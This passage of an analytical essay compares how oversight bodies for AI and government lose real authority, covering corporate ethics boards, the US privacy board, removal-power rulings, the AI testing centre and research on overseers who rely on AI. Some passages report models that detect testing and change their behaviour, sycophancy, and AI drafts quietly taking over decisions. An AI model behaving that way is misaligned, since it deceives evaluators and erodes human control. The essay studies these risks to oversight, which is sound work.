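Unlike the soviets, Google's council ended quickly and publicly. Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The year before, employees had protested against the company's work on software for analysing military drone footage, and Google had published its AI principles. The council's eight members were to meet four times in 2019 to discuss hard questions about applying those principles, such as facial recognition, but they could not veto a product.

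The council's most serious dispute was over its own membership. Google appointed Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and more than 2,500 employees signed a petition for her removal because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. On 4 April Google said the council could not work as intended and ended it.

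Since the council never met, it had no real authority to lose, and its closure is little evidence of whether Google would have followed its advice. The closure does show that employees, and not only management, could bring down an oversight body. Many who signed the petition wanted more independent ethical review but ended up with less.

Google did not appoint another council and relied on internal reviewers. In early 2024 it broke up the central team that had checked new products against its AI principles and moved many of the staff to another department. In February 2025 it removed from those principles its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. An advisory council could not have prevented that change, but its members could have asked for the company's reasons beforehand and told the public if they found them inadequate.

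### Axon's board resigns

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 with members from universities, civil liberties groups, technology and policing. The board could only advise, but at first Axon followed its advice on an important question. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose.

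The Taser drone was a harder test because Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, strongly favoured it. The board spent about a year considering a limited trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers, and in the spring of 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against it. On 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader use than the one the board had just rejected. Board members had learned of the announcement shortly before and urged the company to hold back.

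Nine of the twelve members resigned within days. They wrote that they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner, and objected to both the drones and the constant surveillance that using them in schools would involve. Smith paused the project at about the same time. The resignations drew international coverage and probably made the plan harder to defend, but many other people were also criticising it, so it is difficult to say how much the board influenced his decision.

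The members who resigned influenced Axon more by leaving than the board had by voting. But they could do this only once, and afterward they no longer had access to Axon's plans and could not advise on its next product.

Later in 2022 Axon formed the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces from a watch list of about 7,000 people. Around 50 officers took part. Axon described the trial as early field research rather than a product launch and said the technology had become more accurate since 2019. Barry Friedman, a law professor who resigned from the old board in 2022, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside evaluation.

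## United States oversight agencies that lost members, independence or mandate

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, has had too few members to act almost continuously since January 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed two of its members. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still investigate and sue companies, but a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 lets the president dismiss its members at will. The government's AI testing centre has had three names since 2023 and has tested models throughout, but it has never been able to compel a company to cooperate.

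### How the privacy board lost its quorum

The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to watch over civil liberties. In 2004 Congress created one inside the White House, and the president could dismiss its members at will. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after White House officials heavily edited the board's report to Congress. Later that year Congress made the board an independent agency. It has five seats with staggered six-year terms, and no party can hold more than three.

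The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews what federal agencies do to prevent terrorism and advises them on protecting privacy and civil liberties. It can demand documents from the agencies and it reports to Congress, but it cannot stop a programme. Its advice has sometimes mattered, though. In January 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis. Congress ended the collection in 2015, although a court ruling and two years of public criticism had also pushed it to do so.

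The board needs three members to do business. According to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025), two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails on 21 January 2025 asking them to resign within two days. They refused, and the president dismissed them. The chair was already due to leave, as The Record reports, and the fifth seat was vacant. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

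| Work | With at least three members | With one member |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | The board opens and closes them | Staff continue projects the board has already approved |
| Reports | Members vote on them and can publish dissents | Staff issue reports under rules the full board passed in October 2024 |
| Advice | The board advises agencies formally | The member can speak only in her own name |

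A board can also lack a quorum without any dismissals. The independent board that Congress created in 2007 had no quorum until 2012, because presidents and the Senate had not filled its seats, and it lacked one again from early 2017 to October 2018. Protecting members from dismissal would solve only part of the problem.

### What one member and a staff could still do

In *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc told Hendrix that nothing Williams issued alone could count as an independent, bipartisan review. Williams told a conference that the board was "open for business" and had worked without a quorum several times before.

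Williams is right that the work continues. In April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies also obtain messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners. According to *Events and Press*, PCLOB's own list of its activities, the staff concluded that Section 702 was still among the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats and that reforms since 2023 were helping to protect privacy.

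In 2023, when the board had five members, it split 3 to 2 on this law. The majority wanted agencies to get a court's approval before accessing Americans' messages found through searches, and Williams dissented. All three members of the majority had left by February 2025, so two of them, LeBlanc and Felten, could not publish a dissent from the 2026 report as Williams had in 2023. The report may still be right, because the agencies had changed their procedures since the earlier vote. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the surveillance programme, told people not to "fall for" the report, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

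In the autumn of 2026 the staff also criticised the FBI, reporting that its process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to determine where the bureau put its resources. So the board does not simply repeat the views of the agencies it reviews. The larger loss is that it cannot open new investigations, which matters most when the government starts doing something the old board never thought to examine.

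In July 2026, Trump removed all the members of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan agency that certifies voting machines and distributes federal election money (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). Career staff could continue day-to-day operations, but the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*).

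### The lawsuit over the dismissals

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. The 2007 law does not expressly require the president to have a reason to dismiss a board member, so the Justice Department argued that Congress had given members no protection from removal (MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025)). The two members replied that Congress had deleted the old wording about serving at the president's "pleasure" and had given them fixed terms (MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025)).

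On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the members and ordered their reinstatement. He found that the board's structure and function clearly showed that Congress meant to restrict the president's power to remove them (Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors*). With Williams, the board again had three members for about six weeks, until the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). That October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the FTC (Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)).

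### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces the law on removing officials back to 1926. That year, in *Myers v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down a statute that required the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss a postmaster. President Franklin Roosevelt later dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court made an exception for the FTC and upheld the restriction because it considered the agency's work closer to that of a court or a legislature than to executive work.

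Congress also limited the president's power to remove members of dozens of other commissions. But from 1988 the Supreme Court doubted its earlier description of the FTC as having no executive power, and between 2010 and 2024 it narrowed the exception to the president's removal power so that it covered only expert boards without substantial executive power.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause. A district court reinstated Slaughter, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that order because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* 6–3. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. The FTC exercises executive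 power because it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues in the government's name.

The Constitution has no specific provision on removing officials, so the majority relied on its structure and on the practice of early Congresses. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, objected that early opinion was far more divided than the majority suggested, and that independent agencies had existed since 1887. She also criticised the majority for exempting the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the protections for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". It also found that the administration had not given Lisa Cook, the governor Trump had tried to dismiss, a chance to argue her case (Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

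The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but it leaves similar protections elsewhere in doubt. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the National Labor Relations Board. The refusal left in place a lower court's decision allowing her dismissal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

The privacy board's members may have a better case than Wilcox because their board does not regulate or sue anyone. The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". The appeal was still undecided in mid-November, and James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to preserve the board's independence. Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s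 takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reports that a D.C. Circuit panel heard arguments a few days later about removals from two small government boards. The court may therefore soon clarify how far *Slaughter* reaches.

If the privacy board's members won on this ground, the law would protect the independence of purely advisory bodies but not of agencies that can compel compliance.

### Independence and accountability to voters

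Supporters of the ruling say it puts officials back under the control of someone voters can remove. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that dismissal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Smith (2026) stresses in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the power belongs to any president, not only to Trump. The accountability argument is serious because the FTC can impose large costs on a company or forbid a business practice, and voters who think it has gone too far cannot vote a commissioner out.

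Critics reply that Congress gave these agencies so much power only because they would be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, also thought that Congress might not have granted the power otherwise, and added that it would probably need a veto-proof majority to take the power back. When the Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office in 2025, Justice Elena Kagan warned that a president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*). Minority commissioners cannot win a party-line vote, but they can see the documents and publish dissents, so removing them takes away a source of public information as well as two votes.

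The argument from accountability is much weaker for a body that oversees the government. The president has a good claim to direct an agency that enforces the law against companies, but the privacy board examines surveillance by agencies that the president runs. If the president can dismiss the board's members whenever their findings are unwelcome, voters may have less information to hold the president accountable.

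### What this means for the FTC and a future AI regulator

The FTC has kept its powers but lost its independence. Its rules count a majority of the members in office as a quorum, so it can keep working after some are dismissed. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI about safety incidents. But a president could now tell it to drop an investigation of a favoured AI company, or to investigate one that had criticised the government, and could dismiss commissioners who refused. The Soviet inspectorate Rabkrin was in a similar position by 1930, with great power over the managers it inspected but very little over the leaders it served. Unlike Rabkrin, the FTC still has to justify its actions in court.

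Congress would probably face the same problem with a new AI regulator. A commission that could fine developers or block a training run would be acting against private parties, so the president could probably remove its members at will, whatever the statute said.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's influence, including quorum rules and supermajority requirements. Suppose a five-member commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to act. It would need at least one vote from the other party. But if the president dismissed both minority members, the remaining three could not reach four votes, and the commission could not act. If the law instead required four-fifths of the members in office, the same three could act on their own. Requiring a fixed four votes therefore makes the commission harder to misuse but easier to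 paralyse than requiring four-fifths of the members in office.

The White House has also considered leaving some of this work to the industry. In October 2026 it launched a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The president might find it harder to dismiss the leaders of such a private body, but the companies it oversaw might choose and pay them.

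### The AI Safety Institute changes its name twice

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026. Friesen (2024) notes in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a page updated this year, that the order also led NASA to revise its wording.

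NIST's documents show that the testing continued and expanded. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). NIST had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Some of the new tests take place in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This lets the centre study threats it could not discuss openly, but will make it harder for outsiders to learn what it found and whether a company acted on it.

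| | Before June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with announced testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | Those two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Main concerns | AI safety broadly, including national security | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, plus the capabilities and security of foreign models |
| Role towards industry | Research partner on safety | Industry's main contact in government, which also resists "burdensome" foreign regulation |
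| Power to compel a company | None | None |

The centre's mandate changed more in 2025 than in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats, almost word for word, tasks that SSTI reported Commerce had set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre has also kept publishing. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and on 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with particular tasks (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

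The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and there seems to be no official figure for how many people work at the centre now. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post and therefore a weaker source, puts the centre's operating budget at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two previous years. If that is right, the centre has the same money to cover at least five American developers instead of two, as well as foreign models.

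The US AI Safety Institute kept most of its work when it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, unlike the soviets, which kept their name while their work moved elsewhere. MacKenzie's 2025 article *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission". That judgement has held up fairly well for testing related to national security. But the centre's position is fragile, because a cabinet secretary could rewrite its tasks without asking Congress, and companies take part voluntarily.

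### Evaluators inside the laboratories

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks has a point, since developers who help design their own supervision may shape it to suit themselves. Evaluators who work in a company's offices every day could also come to depend on its goodwill.

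OpenAI had already invited four outside organisations to evaluate its systems from inside the company. A statute could give such evaluators a legal right of access, so that a company could not remove them after an embarrassing finding. The statute would also need to set their tasks and funding, or a future secretary could narrow their work as Lutnick narrowed the AI Safety Institute's.

Dismissal is harder to prevent, because evaluators with a legal right to enter a private laboratory and demand its records might well count as exercising executive power, even if they could not block anything. They could avoid this by working for Congress. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, is one example. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss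 them. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress's evaluators could therefore investigate and report, but an executive agency would have to make any decision to block training. A president could still tell that agency to do nothing, though Congress would already have the evaluators' report.

The statute would also have to cover vacancies. Before the privacy board lost its members, it passed rules that let its staff keep publishing reports. Congress could write a similar rule into law and also let senior staff open new investigations, which the privacy board's staff cannot do. It could keep members in office until their successors arrive, although this would not stop a president from dismissing them.

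What happens when the regulator fails to act matters just as much. If companies may train a model unless the regulator objects, removing the regulator's members removes the restriction. Sovnarkom's decrees worked this way, taking effect unless VTsIK met and annulled them. If companies need approval first, a regulator with no members would stop the most advanced training. Companies would have a strong reason to press for new appointments, but a president could also halt that training across the industry by dismissing a few people.

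## How decisions leave a body that still exists

The soviets lost power by almost every route in these cases. The AI oversight bodies show fewer of them, usually in a milder form. Control of appointments is the most common in both groups. Dependence on others for information may matter most for AI, because an overseer can keep every formal power and still approve whatever better-informed people or AI systems propose.

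### Seven routes compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the public record. "No" means only that there is no public sign of the body losing decisions in that way. Google's and Axon's boards do not appear because they could only advise, so they had no decision-making power to lose.

| Body | Urgent exceptions | Smaller group acts for the whole | Appointments | Another loyalty | Agenda and timing | Staff and information | Narrower jurisdiction |
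|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National soviets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local soviets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Rabkrin | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | In its early years | No |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board and SSC | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's trust | No | No | Partly | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
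| US privacy board | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | No | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| US AI testing centre | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | Partly | Partly |

Exceptions for urgent decisions usually begin for a good reason, since a government at war cannot wait weeks for a committee to meet. They become normal when the people who claim urgency also judge whether it exists, as Sovnarkom did, and when they have no deadline for seeking approval afterwards. No AI oversight body is known to have lost decisions this way, though a company's freedom to label a decision as routine engineering is similar.

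Small groups also take over from large ones for practical reasons. After VTsIK stopped meeting, its Presidium acquired its powers. OpenAI's board, by contrast, strengthened oversight by giving its safety committee a defined task and a written power to halt releases.

Those who choose a body's members seldom need to overrule it. The Communist leadership had further control through voting discipline in the party fraction. Party membership alone did not ensure obedience, as the Communist deputies who defied the leadership in 1989 showed. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is therefore a fairly weak form of this route, because the shared directors have two sets of duties but nobody is known to instruct them how to vote.

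Narrowing a body's official jurisdiction was rare. It happened to the local soviets and, to some extent, to the American testing centre, whose list of subjects shrank while its list of companies grew. Leaders may have often left charters alone because rewriting one is public and invites objections. The choice of cases also partly explains the rarity, since a body that lost its whole jurisdiction would look abolished and be left out of the table.

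### Convenience and intention

Some of these changes were deliberate. Red Guards dispersed elected soviets, and the president dismissed the privacy board's members, though the dismissals alone do not show that he wanted the board's reviews to stop. Other changes needed no plan, such as the commissars' habit of taking disputes to the Politburo for a quick answer.

The two often mix, because an arrangement that begins as a convenience gives some people an interest in keeping it. Sovnarkom's supposedly temporary lawmaking had defenders like Steklov within months.

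Drift is also a poor excuse once leaders know about it and refuse to repair it. The party congress that rejected Osinsky's remedies for VTsIK in 1919 may have thought them unworkable during a civil war, but that explanation was much weaker by 1922, when the party turned down his next proposal.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Fixed meeting dates, deadlines for approving urgent measures and a larger staff can correct drift. They do little against leaders who want the body to be weak, because those leaders can ignore the dates and cut the staff. An overseer in that position needs someone outside the organisation, such as a court or an attorney general, who can enforce its rights.

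### How an informed subordinate comes to decide

In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority can move without any change in the rules. The subordinate in effect decides when it understands a proposal and the overseer does not. The probability of this is (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the chance that the overseer understands the proposal and *e* is the chance that the subordinate does.

| Overseer informed (*E*) | Subordinate informed (*e*) | Overseer decides | Subordinate decides | Nothing goes ahead |
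|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 4% | 16% |

The first two rows show what happens when *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while the subordinate stays equally well informed. Workload alone could cause such a fall. Suppose a committee has time to study 40 proposals a month. If the staff submit 50, it understands 80 percent of them, but if they submit 400, it understands only 10 percent, even though its members are just as able and work just as hard.

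The third row is there because a real subordinate would not stay equally well informed. In the model, the subordinate gathers information until

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*),

where *b* is what the subordinate gains from its favourite project and *g*′(*e*) is the cost of a little more information. When *E* is high, the overseer will probably make the choice anyway, so the effort is often wasted. When *E* falls, the effort pays off more often and *e* rises. If the cost of extra information rises in proportion to *e*, a subordinate who is informed 90 percent of the time under the inattentive overseer would be informed only 20 percent of the time under the attentive one. The subordinate's share of decisions then rises from 4 percent to 81 percent as *E* falls.

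This shift raises the share of projects that go ahead from 84 to 91 percent, a benefit Aghion and Tirole call initiative. Whether the overseer gains depends on *α*, the fraction of its best possible result that it gets on average from the subordinate's favourite project. Ignoring the effort of gathering information, the attentive overseer expects a payoff of 0.8 + 0.04*α* and the inattentive one 0.1 + 0.81*α*. The inattentive overseer does better only if *α* is above about 0.91. People who disagree about whether a passive safety committee is a problem may be disagreeing about how closely the company's interests match the public's.

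In the same model, the subordinate gets a fraction *β* of *b* when the overseer's favourite project goes ahead. The subordinate gains from a better-informed overseer only if *β* is greater than *e*. Staff who understand 90 percent of proposals, for example, would want the overseer to know more only if *β* were above 0.9. Better-informed staff therefore have less reason to share what they know, even if they never lie.

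If some proposals would do real harm, an uninformed overseer still has one good defence, which is to withhold approval until the subordinate proves that its proposal is not one of them. OpenAI's safety committee seems to do this when it delays a final review to get more information. The defence works only where a decision needs approval in advance and the overseer can verify the proof.

### Overseers who rely on AI for reports and drafts

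AI could raise or lower *E*. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that it could make government agencies easier for courts, Congress and the public to understand. In the model, *E* rises when information is easier to get, so a small committee with good AI tools might check far more than before.

But AI also increases the amount to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI-written research could overwhelm human overseers long before any of it is too difficult for experts. The committee with 400 proposals has this problem.

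Whether AI tools inform an overseer depends on how people use them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) gave people testing AI systems a tool that drafted their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 reports without changing a word. The median report was 52 words, compared with 16 for people without the AI tools. One participant admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it". The unedited reports were not necessarily wrong, since some drafts may have needed no changes, but the results show that a longer report can contain less of the auditor's own thought.

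People also judge AI output by signs that are easy to produce. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent prose or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but an overseer who relies on them will tend to miss errors in well-written work.

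Older research suggests that such dependence is common but not inevitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and they anchored on it. But Stevenson found that after Kentucky introduced a risk tool, judges first adjusted to its recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier practice. The judges evidently kept their independence, though we can't tell from this whether they were right to ignore the tool.

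An overseer could also use one AI system to check another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks in which the evidence of any error was always visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done made some of the AI overseers confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. A committee that received many false alarms might start to ignore them, so too much suspicion could also weaken oversight.

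The overseer may also adopt the priorities of whoever built the tool. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to managers who use commercial AI models. A model that selects which options to present can gain real authority even though the manager still signs the decision. Park tested four models on 20 two-way choices and on ranking tasks. The study also compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after the training that gives a model its values, and found that the later version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it.

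Park's mathematics shows why better instructions may not help. The distance between a model's usual behaviour and an even split between two options is 0.51 nats (a standard unit for the difference between probabilities) if the model normally picks one option 90 percent of the time, and 2.76 nats if it picks it 99.9 percent of the time. Simple choices in an experiment are very different from a safety report, and some rigidity is useful because it also makes a model harder to talk into bad advice. Still, a safety committee that used the company's own model to summarise the company's tests would be relying on the company for both the tests and the summary.

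Disclosure is the usual remedy for an uninformed overseer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements and argues that disclosure helps less as AI systems become more capable. The software that some American courts use to predict reoffending is a trade secret, but any statistician could assess it if the owner had to reveal it. Recent frontier models can detect testing and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model may not show how it will act. Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The most capable systems also had some of the weakest rules, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from that of weak rules.

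### The Chancellor Trap

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) describes the same problem at the scale of a state. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern by processing information. AI systems that find documents, rank them and write drafts could acquire *potestas* while officials keep *auctoritas*. This could happen without any system seeking power, because officials would approve drafts without checking them properly, which takes about as much work as writing them.

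The argument rests partly on three episodes from imperial China.

- **Qin dynasty, third century BC.** The chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept silent and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had the last group prosecuted, and the rest learned not to contradict him.
- **Tang dynasty, after the An Lushan Rebellion of the 750s.** The emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first.
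- **Ming dynasty, from 1380.** The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in order to rule alone, which left the throne with more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved it in red ink.

The Tang and Ming episodes closely resemble what happened to the soviets. The eunuchs' power began as an exception for urgent business, and the Ming secretaries wrote drafts for an overloaded superior, much as others prepared the bills VTsIK voted on. The Ming case also shows that concentrating formal authority in one place can reduce real authority there, because *E* falls as work piles up.

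The story of the deer fits the argument less well, because Zhao Gao deliberately frightened officials into silence, while the argument is about power shifting gradually for convenience. Niu compares the officials to AI models that learn to agree with their users because people reward agreement. But those models tell the person in charge what that person wants to hear, whereas Zhao's officials contradicted the emperor to please a rival.

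The precedent as a whole is only suggestive. Niu quotes histories compiled by officials of later dynasties, who often had little sympathy for eunuchs or overly powerful ministers. Niu also chose the episodes because each illustrates a mechanism. They show that intermediaries can take over in these ways, but not how often rulers managed to prevent it.

Niu adds 80 observations from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, measuring whether a public database recorded any AI failure in a country each year. A rise of 0.1 in the United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure the following year. This estimate is statistically significant only at the loose 10 percent level. The estimate from a second method is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it uses just six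 countries and 48 observations. The index did not predict the number of incidents per person.

Niu interprets the pattern as a sign that efficient administrations absorb failures before the public notices them, but accepts that these countries may just be safer. More basically, the data do not measure who makes decisions. The index covers online services rather than officials' use of AI, and many AI failures involve private companies. The UN publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 independent ones would. The result is compatible with the Chancellor Trap but is a weak test of it.

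Two government scandals are better evidence. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials could in theory review each family's file, but a computer's risk classification sent families into harsh debt collection. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system issued debt notices to welfare recipients, who then had to disprove the debts. In both cases human review formally existed but failed for a long time. A parliamentary inquiry and a royal commission eventually exposed the errors, so bodies outside the administration had kept some real authority.

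Niu suggests keeping reviewers informed by having AI systems list the documents they found but left out, and by requiring officials to inspect some evidence before approving a draft. An overseer could use the lists to see patterns in what the system omits. But both measures take time, and an overloaded reviewer might approve the list of omissions as quickly as the draft.

### Gradual Disempowerment

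*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much larger claim that humanity as a whole could lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them fairly content, and some of them can refuse its orders.

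If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep people in charge will fall behind those that do not. As governments and employers need people less, they have less reason to satisfy them. People's loss of control over the economy also spreads to politics and culture, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence both. Elections and oversight boards might remain but "struggle to exercise real control". In the worst case, people could no longer secure even their basic needs, and the change would be permanent.

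Soviet history only partly supports this argument. The soviets lost their power even though the Communist Party depended heavily on workers, peasants and soldiers, so a state's need for people does not protect the institutions that represent them. That need did give people some leverage outside those institutions. The leadership allowed freer village elections in the mid-1920s because it wanted the peasants' cooperation, and it reversed the policy when it turned to force. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this kind of leverage.

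Employees' leverage can also work against overseers. In OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, staff defeated the board by threatening to walk out. If AI could do most of their work, a future board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout. But a chief executive could also ignore employees who objected to an unsafe release.

Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and can become less responsive as a result. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government no longer needs taxes. But an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices, so neither example shows what would happen if AI did that work too.

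The danger depends largely on whether organisations that keep humans in control lose to those that do not. A law that binds every company in a country can remove this disadvantage among them, but not between rival countries. The danger also depends on whether people use AI to strengthen their own oversight as quickly as others use it to replace them. The paper gives reasons to take the danger seriously but does not test them.

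*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, provides a partial test. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, and the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

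Users also rated these conversations more positively than average, which fits the idea that people may hand over judgement willingly, as an overseer might when given a convenient draft. But the study measures individuals, mostly in their private lives. A low rate of harm in conversations about relationships is weak evidence about whether a parliament or a safety committee still controls its decisions.

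### Ethics suppression and governance inversion

Two other papers from 2026 look for the cause inside organisations. The first, *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026), defines ethics suppression as a condition in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. It differs from ethics washing, which concerns a company's public image. The paper proposes that competition causes ethics suppression, because pressure to release products shortens reviews, spreads responsibility across departments and leaves ethics staff with no way to force a decision.

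Frimpong used public documents and press reports to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and found that their ethics structures were more visible than powerful. The evidence includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI.

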